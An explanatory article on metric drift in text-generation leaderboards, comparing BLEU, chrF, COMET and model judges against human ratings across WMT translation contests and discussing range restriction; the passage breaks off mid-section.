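# Why leaderboards with one fixed automatic metric fail as text generators improve, and the changing alternatives

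## Leaderboards, automatic metrics and how a metric is validated

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks computer systems by how well they perform a given task. In language technology, many leaderboards rank generators, which are systems that produce free text, such as a translation or summary of a news article or a caption for a photograph. Teams run their generators on the same inputs, called the test set, and submit the outputs. The leaderboard scores each generator and sorts the table by score.

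Free text is hard to score with an answer key. A sentence, for example, has more good translations than any key could list. People who know both languages can judge a translation, but they are slow and expensive, and a team may want to compare dozens of versions of its generator in a week. Leaderboards therefore rely on an automatic metric, a program that scores an output without a person reading it. Most metrics compare the output with a reference, a human-written answer to the same input. Once the references exist, a metric is very fast, costs almost nothing to run and gives reproducible scores (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021, *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*).

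Leaderboard operators usually pick one metric that agrees with human judgments of the systems available at the time, and then keep it. In *Bidimensional Leaderboards*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021) argue that this agreement can collapse when generators become more powerful or when generators of different types compete. They propose the Billboard, a leaderboard that accepts new metrics as well as new generators. Judging their argument requires knowing what the metrics compute and how researchers validate them.

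### How BLEU scores a translation

BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues published in 2002, is the metric that translation researchers have used most. It works with n-grams, runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, BLEU takes the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and counts a repeated n-gram no more often than the reference contains it. These four shares are the precisions $p_1$ to $p_4$. The score is their geometric mean times a brevity penalty, BP:

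$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

BP equals 1 when the output is at least as long as the reference. When the output is shorter, with $c$ words against the reference's $r$, BP equals $e^{1-r/c}$, which penalizes a generator that achieves high precision by translating only the easy words. Researchers usually multiply the final score by 100.

Suppose the reference is "The patient should not take this medicine with alcohol". One generator produces a near-copy, "The patient should now take this medicine with alcohol". Another produces a paraphrase, "The patient must avoid combining this medicine with alcohol". All three sentences have nine words, so the brevity penalty does not apply.

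| | Near-copy with "now" for "not" | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Single words found in the reference | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Two-word runs | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Three-word runs | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Four-word runs | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| BLEU | 59.7 | 35.5 |

The sentence that could harm a patient scores 24 points higher than the safe one. A looser but still good version, "Patients must not drink while on this drug", scores zero because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference.

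Researchers rarely apply BLEU to one sentence, though. They normally pool the n-gram counts of the whole test set, and over a few thousand sentences accidents of this kind partly cancel out. (*Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (2024) argues for averaging the scores of single sentences instead.) But a generator that regularly rewords things loses points on sentence after sentence, however good its wording, and those losses don't cancel out. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) note that current language models excel at producing valid answers that do not share the vocabulary of a single human writer.

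### ROUGE, chrF, COMET and model judges

ROUGE scores summaries much as BLEU scores translations, by counting the word sequences a text shares with a reference, but in its original form it measures how much of the reference the summary recovers. A variant, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order.

The metric chrF compares runs of characters instead of words. If the reference says "patient" and the output says "patients", the output still gets most of the credit, which helps in languages whose words take many endings. But chrF would still give the "now" sentence above a very high score, since only one letter differs.

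COMET is a learned metric, trained on past human ratings. It turns the source sentence, the translation and the reference into vectors of numbers and uses them to predict the rating a person would give, so it can credit a paraphrase where BLEU cannot. According to Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, the widely used 2022 version learned from ratings collected in translation contests between 2017 and 2019, and from one other collection. It therefore learned what a good translation looks like largely from the machine translations of those years. The related metric CometKiwi is reference-free, meaning that it judges a translation from the source alone. BLEU, ROUGE, chrF and COMET are reference-based.

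A model judge is a general language model, or a vision-language model for images, prompted to score outputs in text. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) lists as advantages that a judge can be adapted to another task or criterion by changing the prompt, and that it can give reasons for its score. It also lists drawbacks. Small changes to the prompt can alter the scores, and judges tend to favour longer outputs. Most models used as judges are also commercial products that their owners update often, so a team that repeats an evaluation a year later may get different numbers, although repeatability was one of the reasons for having an automatic metric.

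### The human ratings behind a metric

Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same outputs, which is called meta-evaluation. Translation has the most ratings because WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, runs open contests and pays people to judge the entries. Even WMT can't afford human judgments for every language pair. The 2025 contest had 60 systems and 30 language pairs, and *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports human evaluation for half of the pairs.

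Three rating methods recur in this literature. In direct assessment, the rater gives the whole translation one score for how adequately it conveys the source. The method is quick, and organizers have often used crowdworkers for it, but the score depends heavily on how each rater interprets the scale.

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) replaces the rater's overall impression with a list of errors. The rater marks each error in the text, assigns it a category such as punctuation or fluency, and calls it minor or major. Each minor error generally adds –1 to the score, and each major error –5. WMT (2026) describes a minor error as an imperfection that leaves the core message intact, and a major error as one that confuses the meaning or misrepresents the source. The near-copy in the example above has one major error and scores –5, while the paraphrase scores 0, which reverses BLEU's ranking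 of the two.

ESA, or Error Span Annotation, falls between the two. The rater marks error spans and their severity but not their category, then sets a score from 0 to 100 on a slider. According to Lavie and colleagues, the guidance in the 2025 contest described 0 as broken, 33 as flawed, 66 as good and 100 as perfect. Fourteen of the 16 language pairs in their study used ESA and two used MQM. For 2026, WMT moved to a contrastive form of ESA, in which the rater sees several translations of the same document together. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on English–Japanese translations by 12 models and found it faster and less noisy than rating one translation at a time.

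None of these methods yields the truth about a translation. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) observes that raters differ in skill, training, motivation and leniency, and finds that on some tasks a language model agrees with human raters about as well as they agree with each other. Kasai and colleagues looked at Chinese–English translations and news summaries that crowdworkers and experts had scored very differently, and had another reader decide who was right. The reader mostly sided with the experts. Crowdworkers had marked down a valid translation because its structure differed from the reference, and had passed fluent sentences that were inaccurate. The check was small, with 20 or 25 examples of each kind of disagreement, and for the summaries the reader was the paper's first author. Still, the crowdworkers' mistakes resemble BLEU's, so validating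 a metric on their ratings alone may fail to expose the same mistakes in the metric.

### Correlation and pairwise accuracy

Two numbers express how well a metric agrees with people. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. With metric scores $x_i$, human scores $y_i$ and averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

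A value of 1 means a perfect rising line, 0 means no linear relation, and –1 means a perfect falling line. Pairwise accuracy, a simpler measure, is the share of all possible pairs of generators in which the metric and the human raters rank the same one higher. The 2025 contest used a softened version that also accounts for how certain each ranking is.

Pearson correlation and pairwise accuracy can disagree badly. Imagine four generators, A to D, to which people give average scores of 84, 82, 80 and 40, and a metric that gives them 30, 31, 32 and 10. The Pearson correlation is 0.99, but the metric ranks the best three in reverse order, and its pairwise accuracy is three out of six, no better than chance. The high correlation depends on the weak generator D, and without it $r$ falls to –1. Kasai and colleagues mention such outliers as a known problem in ranking metrics. Conversely, a correlation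 can drop merely because the generators have become more alike (range restriction), which complicates much of the evidence on later systems.

Either number can measure agreement at two levels. Researchers compare scores for single outputs, usually a sentence or a paragraph, at segment level, and each generator's average score at system level. Averaging removes much of the random error, so system-level figures tend to be higher. For the 2022 version of COMET, *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation of Czech Sentence Embeddings* (2025) reports 0.97 at system level and 0.66 at segment level on data from 2021, and 0.93 and 0.51 on data from 2022.

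A metric can also do well at one level and poorly at the other. In the 2025 contest, large language models led at system level, but three older reference-based baselines, including chrF, ranked near the top at segment level. Lavie and colleagues call that result surprising and do not claim to have explained it.

System-level correlation fits a leaderboard's purpose of ranking whole generators, but it rests on few data points. A contest with 15 generators gives only 15 averages, and many metrics then tie. Kasai and colleagues therefore rank metrics by segment-level Pearson correlation and report a system-level rank correlation next to it. The drawback is that a metric that separates clear translations from botched ones may score highest on segments without being the most reliable way to rank two strong generators.

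### The assumption, and three ways it can fail

Validation tests a metric on generators whose outputs people have rated. A leaderboard then applies the metric, often for years, to generators that nobody has rated. This practice assumes that the metric will rank later generators correctly. The assumption fails when a fixed metric loses agreement with human judgment as generators change, which is called metric drift.

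The Czech study just mentioned gives reason to doubt the assumption. BLEU's system-level correlation with human scores fell from 0.94 on its 2021 data to 0.54 on its 2022 data. But both the test texts and the generators changed between those years, so the fall alone does not show that newer generators caused it. It also helps to specify what has failed, because "the metric no longer works" can mean three different things.

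A metric's scores can be too high or too low even when it ranks systems correctly. Suppose a metric gives every machine translation five points more than a human translation of equal quality. This bias doesn't change the ranking on a leaderboard that lists only machines, but it could make machines appear to have caught up with human translators when they have not.

A metric can also rank systems in the wrong order, which defeats the purpose of a leaderboard. Marie and colleagues give an example from the 2020 Japanese–English translation contest. NiuTrans ranked first on BLEU with 26.6 points and Tohoku-AIP-NTT second with 25.5, a statistically significant difference. Human raters ranked Tohoku-AIP-NTT first. It also ranked first on chrF, but by 0.536 to 0.535, too small a difference to be significant. A paper that reported only BLEU scores would have named the wrong winner, and a significance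 test would have supported that result. The test measures only whether the difference in BLEU is likely to hold up on another sample of sentences, not whether BLEU measures quality.

In the third case, the metric cannot separate the best generators. The Chinese–English contest of the same year comes close to this. The top four systems scored between 36.6 and 36.9 on BLEU, with Volctrans tied for the lowest of these scores. On chrF, Volctrans scored significantly higher than the other leading systems, and human raters also ranked it first. That human ranking is open to dispute. Kasai and colleagues note that professional translators who later re-rated part of the 2020 contest with MQM produced a substantially different ranking. Sometimes the problem is the test set, and no metric could fix it. When the best generators all score near the maximum, the test is saturated and can no longer be used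 to detect a better generator.

Evidence that a metric fails in one way doesn't show that it fails in another. A metric may overrate machine-generated text but still rank the systems correctly. When the top systems' scores are close, noise may hide a correct ranking. A low correlation with human ratings can come from either a wrong ranking or noise among close scores.

### Which metrics papers use

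A drifting metric does more damage when more people rely on it alone, and most translation researchers have relied on BLEU alone. Marie and colleagues read 769 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences between 2010 and 2020 that compared translation systems. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of them, and 74.3% used it with no other metric and no human evaluation. For 2019 and 2020 that share was 82.1%. Over the same decade researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics, most of which reportedly agreed better with human judgments. Of the 108, 89% never appeared in a translation paper at these conferences other than the one proposing them.

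Kasai and colleagues repeated the exercise for the 2021 NAACL and ACL conferences. They found that 68% of the translation papers evaluated their models solely by BLEU and only 5% used recent metrics such as COMET, and that 66% of the summarization papers used only ROUGE for automatic evaluation.

Kasai and colleagues believe that people who build generators keep using BLEU despite better metrics because they value consistency and accessibility over long periods, and BLEU lets them compare new results with old ones. Marie and colleagues suspect the same, and add that differences in BLEU points feel familiar and that reviewers sometimes ask for BLEU by name. They also show that these comparisons are only partly consistent. Nearly 40% of the papers from 2019 and 2020 copied scores from earlier papers for comparison, often without checking that the earlier team had prepared its text in the same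 way. Preparation alone can change a score by more than many published improvements. The same Tohoku-AIP-NTT translations scored 25.5 or 27.8 depending on how the text was split into words before scoring.

In the most recent large survey, Yang and colleagues used three language models to extract evaluation details from 14,171 papers published between 2020 and 2025, checked samples by hand, and analysed 3,334 papers on text generation. The share of translation papers reporting BLEU fell from 88.6% in 2020 to 61.8% in 2025, while the share reporting COMET reached 39.0%. These shares include papers that also report other metrics, so they are not comparable with the 74.3% and 68% figures, which cover only papers that report a single metric. Across the whole field, they found that researchers have typically added newer metrics without dropping BLEU and ROUGE.

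The bigger shift is towards model judges. Fewer than 1% of the papers used them before 2023, and 46% did in 2025. Over the six years, the share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%, so model judges are now more common. But they haven't clearly replaced human evaluation, because papers with a model judge were somewhat more likely to include human evaluation too, after adjustment for task, year and conference. Translation is an exception, since only 26% of its papers had any human evaluation and very few used model judges before 2025.

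*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models in general, drawn from papers up to 2024. Many covered subjects such as reasoning and coding, where an answer can be simply right or wrong. Of all 445, 81.3% used exact matching against a stored answer, 17.1% used model judges and 13.0% used human ratings. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

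Model judges could in principle avoid becoming outdated as BLEU did, since users can switch to newer models. But each new judge needs validation, just as BLEU did, and researchers often skip it. In the survey by Yang and colleagues, 254 of the 679 papers that used a model judge (37.4%) compared its scores with human ratings. In a subset of 70 papers that the team read by hand, the judges agreed moderately well with people on overall quality, but the median correlation for fluency and coherence was around 0.4 or lower.

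## Evidence from yearly translation contests

Observing metric drift requires scoring new generators with the same metric every year and comparing the scores with new human ratings. The WMT contests come closest to this. WMT began as a workshop in 2006, and Kocmi and colleagues count the 2025 contest as its 20th edition. Each year a companion contest tests automatic metrics against the new human ratings, and its organisers run older metrics as baselines. WMT still listed BLEU among the baselines for 2026, and its archive of human ratings goes back to 2008.

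The generators changed over those years. In 2006 most research systems were statistical, piecing translations together from phrases counted in large collections of translated text. Neural networks replaced them in the second half of the 2010s, and most of the 36 teams that entered in 2025 used large language models. If metrics agree less with human judgments when generators change, the contest results should show it.

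### BLEU's record from 2006 to 2022

In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), Chris Callison-Burch, Miles Osborne and Philipp Koehn studied the Arabic–English entries in a 2005 contest run by the US standards institute NIST. The entry that human judges ranked first, a machine translation edited by English speakers, came only sixth on BLEU. With that entry included, BLEU accounted for just 14% of the variation in the human scores for adequacy. In a second comparison, BLEU underrated Systran, a commercial system that translated with hand-written rules, relative to statistical systems.

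Both comparisons mixed different kinds of systems. Statistical systems reused phrases from human translations, so their wording was more likely to match the reference than the wording of a human editor or a rule-based system. These results show that BLEU favored statistical systems at one moment, not that it got worse over time. They do suggest that a similar bias could distort rankings whenever a field moves from one technique to another, because old and new types of system then compete on the same leaderboard.

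By 2019 neural systems dominated, and the organisers of the metrics contest checked whether metrics could still rank the strongest ones. In *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2019) computed each metric's correlation with human scores over all the systems in a language pair, then repeatedly dropped the weakest systems and recomputed the correlation on the top N that remained. For English–German, they went from 22 systems down to four. Correlations that looked excellent over all the systems fell as N shrank, sometimes below zero, which means the metric tended to give higher scores to the systems people rated lower.

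This result was alarming because leaderboard readers care most about the top few places. But with a smaller N, there are fewer data points and they span a narrower range of quality, so the correlation can fall even if the metric is no worse. A later reanalysis disputes that the systems' strength caused the fall.

For the 2022 contest, Freitag, Rei and colleagues collected MQM ratings from professionals for English–German, English–Russian and Chinese–English. They reported the results in *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (2022), whose subtitle begins "Stop Using BLEU". BLEU put 70.8% of the pairs of systems in the same order as the human ratings, compared with 73.4% for chrF, 83.9% for COMET-22 and 85.0% for the best entry, a version of Google's learned metric MetricX. Learned metrics kept their advantage across news, social media, e-commerce and chat texts. These results were a strong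 reason to switch from BLEU to COMET in 2022.

### How the 2025 contest tested 48 automatic raters

The 2025 contest is the most detailed test so far of whether that advice still holds. Lavie and colleagues tested 48 "auto-raters", their term for both metrics and model judges, on around 20 translation systems in each of 16 language pairs. Fourteen of the pairs had reference translations. Nine of the auto-raters were baselines, 27 came from participating teams, and 12 were general language models that the organisers ran with one standard prompt.

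At system level the organisers used soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which compares degrees of certainty instead of counting correctly ordered pairs. For each pair of systems $i$ and $j$, a significance test on the human scores gives a p-value $p^h_{ij}$, and the same test on the metric's scores gives $p^m_{ij}$. With $N$ systems,

$$\text{SPA} = \binom{N}{2}^{-1} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \left|p^h_{ij} - p^m_{ij}\right|\right)$$

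Suppose the human scores clearly favour system $i$ (p = 0.02). A metric that also clearly favours $i$ (p = 0.04) scores 0.98 for this pair. A metric that gives no evidence for either system (p = 0.50) scores 0.52, and one that strongly favours $j$ (p = 0.98) scores 0.04.

At segment level they used pairwise accuracy with tie calibration, which compares only translations of the same source text, usually a whole paragraph in 2025. For each pair, a metric earns a point if its scores match the human judgement that one translation is better or that the two are tied. Metrics that produce long decimals almost never give two translations exactly the same score, so without calibration they would miss nearly every human tie. Calibration treats small differences as ties, using the cut-off that gives each metric its highest accuracy.

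The table shows average results on the 14 language pairs with reference translations. YiSi-1 and BERTScore use vectors from a language model to match words by meaning, but they were not trained on human ratings. TASER-Ref prompts OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to assess the translation.

| | Type | System level (SPA) | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Model judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Model judge | 0.846 | 0.549 |
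| Claude 4 | Model judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Word vectors | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Character overlap | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | Word vectors | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | Word overlap | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | Learned | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | Learned | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi-22 | Learned, reference-free | 0.526 | 0.484 |

The best model judges led at system level, but YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore ranked first, second and third at segment level. Three years after the advice to stop using BLEU, it beat COMET-22 at both levels. Model judges' scores also varied widely. The small open model Mistral 7B scored only 0.527 at system level, about the same as CometKiwi-22.

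Lavie and colleagues also computed ordinary pairwise accuracy, the measure used in 2022. COMET-22 was more accurate than BLEU in 2022 but less accurate in 2025. It ordered 70.1% of the pairs correctly, down from 83.9%, while BLEU ordered 76.7% correctly, up from 70.8%. The comparison isn't controlled, because the 2022 figures cover three language pairs with MQM ratings, the 2025 figures cover 14 with mostly ESA ratings, and the 2022 COMET entry combined the released model with a second one.

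For the developers of MetricX-25, validation on the latest available ratings did not predict how the metric would do on the next set of systems and languages. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, validated it on the 2024 ratings. It clearly beat its predecessor at segment level, where accuracy on Japanese–Chinese, for example, rose from 53.9% to 57.7%, but system-level results were mixed. The predecessor had been among the top three metrics of the 2024 contest, so the new version looked like a strong candidate. A year later, it ranked behind all five string-based and vector-based baselines at both levels.

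### Why older metrics led at segment level

Lavie and colleagues suggest several causes, most of them changes in the test. The organisers deliberately chose difficult source texts. Segments were longer and therefore fewer than in earlier years, and the language pairs and translation quality varied more. Ordinary pairwise accuracy gave almost the same ranking as SPA, so the choice of SPA does not explain why the older metrics did well at system level.

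They also checked whether systems tuned to score well on particular metrics had distorted the results. When they kept only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770 at system level, while BLEU stayed at 0.769. Tuning therefore explains much of COMET-22's deficit against BLEU, but even after this filtering COMET-22 only matched BLEU. The check covered only system-level scores, so it does not explain the segment-level result.

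Twelve of the language pairs with references also had a second set of human scores. Averaged over these twelve, YiSi-1 leads MetricX-25 at segment level by 0.570 to 0.544, but nearly all of that lead comes from Egyptian Arabic and Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal. Without those two languages, both metrics average 0.56, and YiSi-1's lead over COMET-22 shrinks to almost nothing.

When asked for Egyptian Arabic, many systems often produced Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, and for Bhojpuri they produced a mixture of languages. In the ranking by Kocmi and colleagues, human raters gave nine of the 19 Arabic entries an average score below 4 out of 100. A metric that compares the output with an Egyptian reference tends to give the formal variety a lower score, because many of the words differ. MetricX-25 largely failed to detect the problem, although its developers had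 added the country to its input to help it with dialects.

The organisers included a control metric, sentinel-src, which uses only the source text and so gives every translation of a paragraph the same score. Against the second set of ratings for Arabic, sentinel-src got 0.363 by rating every pair a tie. MetricX-25 did no better, at 0.362, while BERTScore got 0.678. On English–Maasai, metrics as different as CometKiwi-22, MetricX-25 and the judge-based GEMBA-v2 all got the same score as sentinel-src, 0.673, presumably because most translations were so bad that the raters scored them equally.

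On single paragraphs, old and learned metrics were roughly level in most languages, so the headline that the old ones won overstates the case. The Arabic results still count against the learned metrics. Their training data came from earlier contests, in which fluent output in the wrong dialect was not a prominent problem. Egyptian Arabic was also new to the contest, so the results can't separate the effect of new generators from that of a new language.

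Other teams found related weaknesses in 2025. One built translations that begin faithfully but continue with fluent, irrelevant text, and CometKiwi and MetricX often gave them high scores. Another tested metrics on 11 language pairs involving sub-Saharan African languages. chrF did about as well as MetricX-25 on these pairs, but most correlations with human ratings were below 0.4, so neither was reliable.

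None of this explains the model judges' low segment-level scores. GPT-4.1 also scored below YiSi-1 on Czech and Icelandic paragraphs, where the dialect problem did not arise.

The older metrics also need good references. The organisers compared language pairs in which human raters ranked the reference above every machine translation with pairs in which it ranked in the middle. With the poorer references, system-level agreement fell by 0.163 for YiSi-1, 0.152 for chrF and 0.151 for BLEU, but by only 0.030 for GPT-4.1. Some judges that don't use the reference did better, although other differences between the languages may have contributed. Kocmi and colleagues found that the human translation reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that had a human translation. As generators overtake the people who write the references, similarity to the reference becomes a worse measure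 of quality.

In the contest's results, a gap of 0.87 BLEU points between two systems meant an 80% chance that the difference was statistically significant on BLEU. The gap had to be 3.0 points for an 80% chance that human raters would also find a significant difference. In 2020, NiuTrans led Tohoku-AIP-NTT by 1.1 points, which is between these thresholds, and human raters ranked the two systems in the opposite order.

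### How reliable the human ratings were

All these results depend on the human scores, which varied greatly in quality. In the 2025 contest, the raters for each language scored a common set of translations, and Kocmi and colleagues correlated their scores. The correlations ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic.

| Translation from English into | Raters | Agreement between raters |
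|---|---|---|
| Maasai | 4 | 0.17 |
| Chinese | 39 | 0.23 |
| Japanese | 40 | 0.28 |
| Russian | 6 | 0.36 |
| Italian | 7 | 0.51 |
| Ukrainian | 2 | 0.64 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 0.69 |
| Bhojpuri | 4 | 0.85 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3 | 0.96 |

High agreement doesn't always mean careful rating. The Arabic scores fell into two clusters, one near zero for the wrong dialect and one much higher, so any two raters who noticed the dialect would agree strongly. In Chinese and Japanese, most systems were good, so raters had to judge small differences, on which people agree less. The range restriction described earlier for metrics therefore applies to human raters too. It also makes drift hardest to detect in the languages with the best generators, where it would matter most.

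Most of the published results on metrics also use only the first of the two human scores for each translation, because the second set arrived too late for a complete analysis.

A study of English–Russian translation raises a more serious doubt. For *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) asked professional linguists to mark errors in 600 translations from the 2024 and 2025 contests. They treated two experts as the standard and measured how well others agreed with them. A third expert marked 46.8% of the errors, while WMT's own raters had marked 12.3%. When choosing the better of two translations, the third expert agreed with the standard 75.3% of the time, and WMT's raters agreed with it 42.7% of the time. GEMBA-ESA, an automatic judge from the 2025 contest, reached 57.3% when run on a newer model.

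If that held generally, some metrics could lose points for being right where the contest's raters were wrong. But the study covers only one language pair, and its translations were selected to make a challenging test. Part of the gap may also come from differences in procedure, since the experts saw competing translations together and used a more detailed rating method than WMT's raters did. The finding also casts more doubt on the segment-level results than on the system-level averages.

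### How far the metrics disagreed with each other

Too many systems entered in 2025 for people to rate them all, so the organisers first ranked them automatically with a combined score called AutoRank. For most languages, AutoRank averaged five metrics. Two were versions of GEMBA-ESA, one using GPT-4.1 and the other Cohere's Command A. The other three were the learned metrics MetricX-24, XCOMET and CometKiwi.

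Kocmi and colleagues examined how well these five metrics agreed on single paragraphs. For each paragraph, they ranked the systems by each metric's score and divided them into deciles. They then measured the gap between the highest and lowest deciles that the metrics gave each translation. A gap of four means, for example, that one metric placed a translation in the second decile and another placed it in the sixth.

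| Distance in deciles | Share of paragraphs |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | 86.35% |
| 4 or more | 55.73% |
| 6 or more | 23.97% |
| 8 or more | 5.83% |

Five metrics that assigned deciles at random would differ by four or more about 94% of the time, so the metrics shared a good deal of information. But on more than half the paragraphs, the choice of metric greatly changed a translation's place in the ranking. Some of these changes are harmless, because when several translations are nearly equal, a tiny difference in score can shift one by several deciles.

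In the most common type of large disagreement, GEMBA-ESA with Command A gave a translation its lowest rank and XCOMET gave it its highest. The two versions of GEMBA-ESA contradicted each other much less often. Metrics of the same type therefore tend to make the same mistakes, so adding a second model judge to a combined score provides less new information than adding a different type of metric. The organisers checked whether outputs that copied the source text or used the wrong language explained the disagreements, but found only weak correlations.

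Averaging over a whole test set removes much of this noise, but not a bias that the metrics share. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the combined ranking for every language pair except one, but human raters placed it considerably lower.

### The 2026 results

The next contest took place in Budapest in October 2026. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), a report on the team's translation models, reproduces some of the official results for metrics, which cover eight priority translation directions. The system-level measure is again a form of SPA. The new segment-level measure is the Pearson correlation between differences in the metric's scores and differences in the human scores, for translations that raters saw on the same screen.

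| | Type | Segment level | System level (SPA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Model judge | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Model judge | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | Learned | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | Character overlap | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| xCOMET XXL | Learned | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| gemba-poly, using Llama 3.3 70B | Model judge | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| BERTScore | Word vectors | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| CometKiwi-22 | Learned, reference-free | 0.426 | 0.724 |

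This time the best model judges led at both levels, and by a wide margin at segment level. BERTScore, which ranked third at segment level in 2025, fell well behind chrF. At system level, chrF still beat COMET-22 and the much larger xCOMET XXL. *Hy-MT3* concludes that all language-model judges clearly outperform conventional metrics, but in its own table one of them, gemba-poly, has a lower average than chrF. The choice of underlying model evidently matters as much as the decision to use a judge.

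Model judges' better segment-level results a year later can't be credited to newer models alone. Newer models probably helped, but the measure, the ratings and the references also changed. The ratings now came from contrastive ESA. For references, WMT planned to use machine translations that people had corrected, or texts selected automatically, instead of translations written from scratch. This may have affected chrF and BERTScore, which depend on the reference, more than the judges that don't use one.

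### What changes from one contest to the next

The 2026 problem also appears in earlier contests. Raters ranked several translations from 2008 to 2015, then moved to direct assessment. Professionals began giving MQM ratings for a few language pairs in 2020, and ESA followed in 2024 and its contrastive form in 2026. The measure of agreement changed from correlation to pairwise accuracy in 2021, then to SPA in 2024. Test segments grew from sentences to paragraphs. The language pairs also change, and WMT (2026) lists 21 for its latest metrics contest, compared with three in 2022.

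When a metric's agreement with human raters drops from one contest to another, any of these changes could be responsible. Comparing metrics within the same year avoids part of the problem, since they are all tested on the same systems and texts, with the same raters. Such comparisons show that COMET-22 led BLEU in 2022 and trailed it in 2025, but not whether the reversal came from better generators, Arabic dialects, longer paragraphs or systems tuned to COMET. To isolate the effect of the generators, researchers would need the same people to rate old and new systems on the same texts, using the same method.

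The contest record can also miss metric errors. In 2025 the organisers used AutoRank to choose about 18 systems per language pair for human rating. If all five metrics underrated a good system, it might never have reached a human rater, and the contest would then have had no evidence of the mistake.

Whatever the cause, the metric that agrees best with human judgments changes from one contest to the next, and it isn't always the newest. In 2022, the best available evidence supported adopting COMET-22. By 2025, a leaderboard that had done so would have ranked systems less accurately, based on the contest's own ratings, than one that had kept BLEU.

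## Statistical tests of whether the decline is real

The main objection to treating a falling correlation as metric drift is that correlation also falls when the compared systems become more alike in quality, an effect called range restriction. Pearson published formulas to correct for it in 1903, according to *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations* (Sackett, Lievens and colleagues, 2007).

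### How narrowing lowers a correlation

Suppose a metric's score rises in a straight line with quality, plus some random scatter that is equally large for good and bad systems. When quality varies a lot, it explains most of the differences in score. When the systems are nearly equal, the scatter explains more of them. Let $r$ be the correlation over the original group of systems, and let $u$ be the standard deviation of quality in the new group divided by the standard deviation in the old one. The correlation in the new group is then

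$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

The formula follows from splitting the variance of the metric's scores into two parts. In the original group, quality accounts for a share $r^2$ of that variance and scatter for the remaining $1-r^2$. Narrowing the range of quality multiplies quality's part by $u^2$ and leaves the scatter unchanged. The new correlation is the square root of quality's new share. Statisticians usually use the reverse calculation to recover the full correlation from a restricted one, as in R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range*.

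If a metric has a correlation of 0.9 and the spread of quality shrinks to 30% of its former size, the correlation drops to $0.27/\sqrt{0.19+0.0729}$, or about 0.53, even though the metric's errors are no larger than before.

Real data behave in much the same way. *Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, uses the scores of people who took both main US college admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT. The scores correlate at 0.66 for the whole group and at 0.43 for those with more than 1200 on the SAT, whose SAT scores are 51% as spread out as the whole group's. The formula predicts 0.41. For sound recordings, *Beyond Correlation* (2024) split data into bands by listeners' ratings and found that the correlations of two established audio-quality metrics shifted considerably within the bands.

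Gross and Fleischman's *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated* gives two conditions for the formula. The relation must be linear with even scatter, and selection must depend on one variable alone. Picking a contest's best systems by human score meets the second condition, but researchers have to check whether a metric meets the first.

Within those limits, the formula can help test whether a narrower spread of quality explains a fall in correlation. In the Czech study described earlier, the spread would have had to shrink to 23% of its earlier size to account for the whole fall in BLEU's correlation from 0.94 to 0.54. But COMET's correlation fell only from 0.97 to 0.93, which corresponds to a spread 63% of its earlier size. With that much narrowing, BLEU's correlation should still have been about 0.87. So narrowing probably explains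 only a small part of BLEU's fall. The rest could come from newer systems, different test texts or chance.

### Outliers and small samples in the WMT19 data

The organisers of the 2019 metrics contest found that correlations fell when they kept only the top few systems. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, reanalysed the same data and found the fall in seven of 18 language pairs. If stronger systems caused the fall, it should have been clearest in the four pairs where the best systems came close to human translators. The correlation fell for two of these, German–English and English–German, but stayed level for English–Russian and rose for English–Chinese. It also fell for English–Kazakh, where even the best systems were far below human quality.

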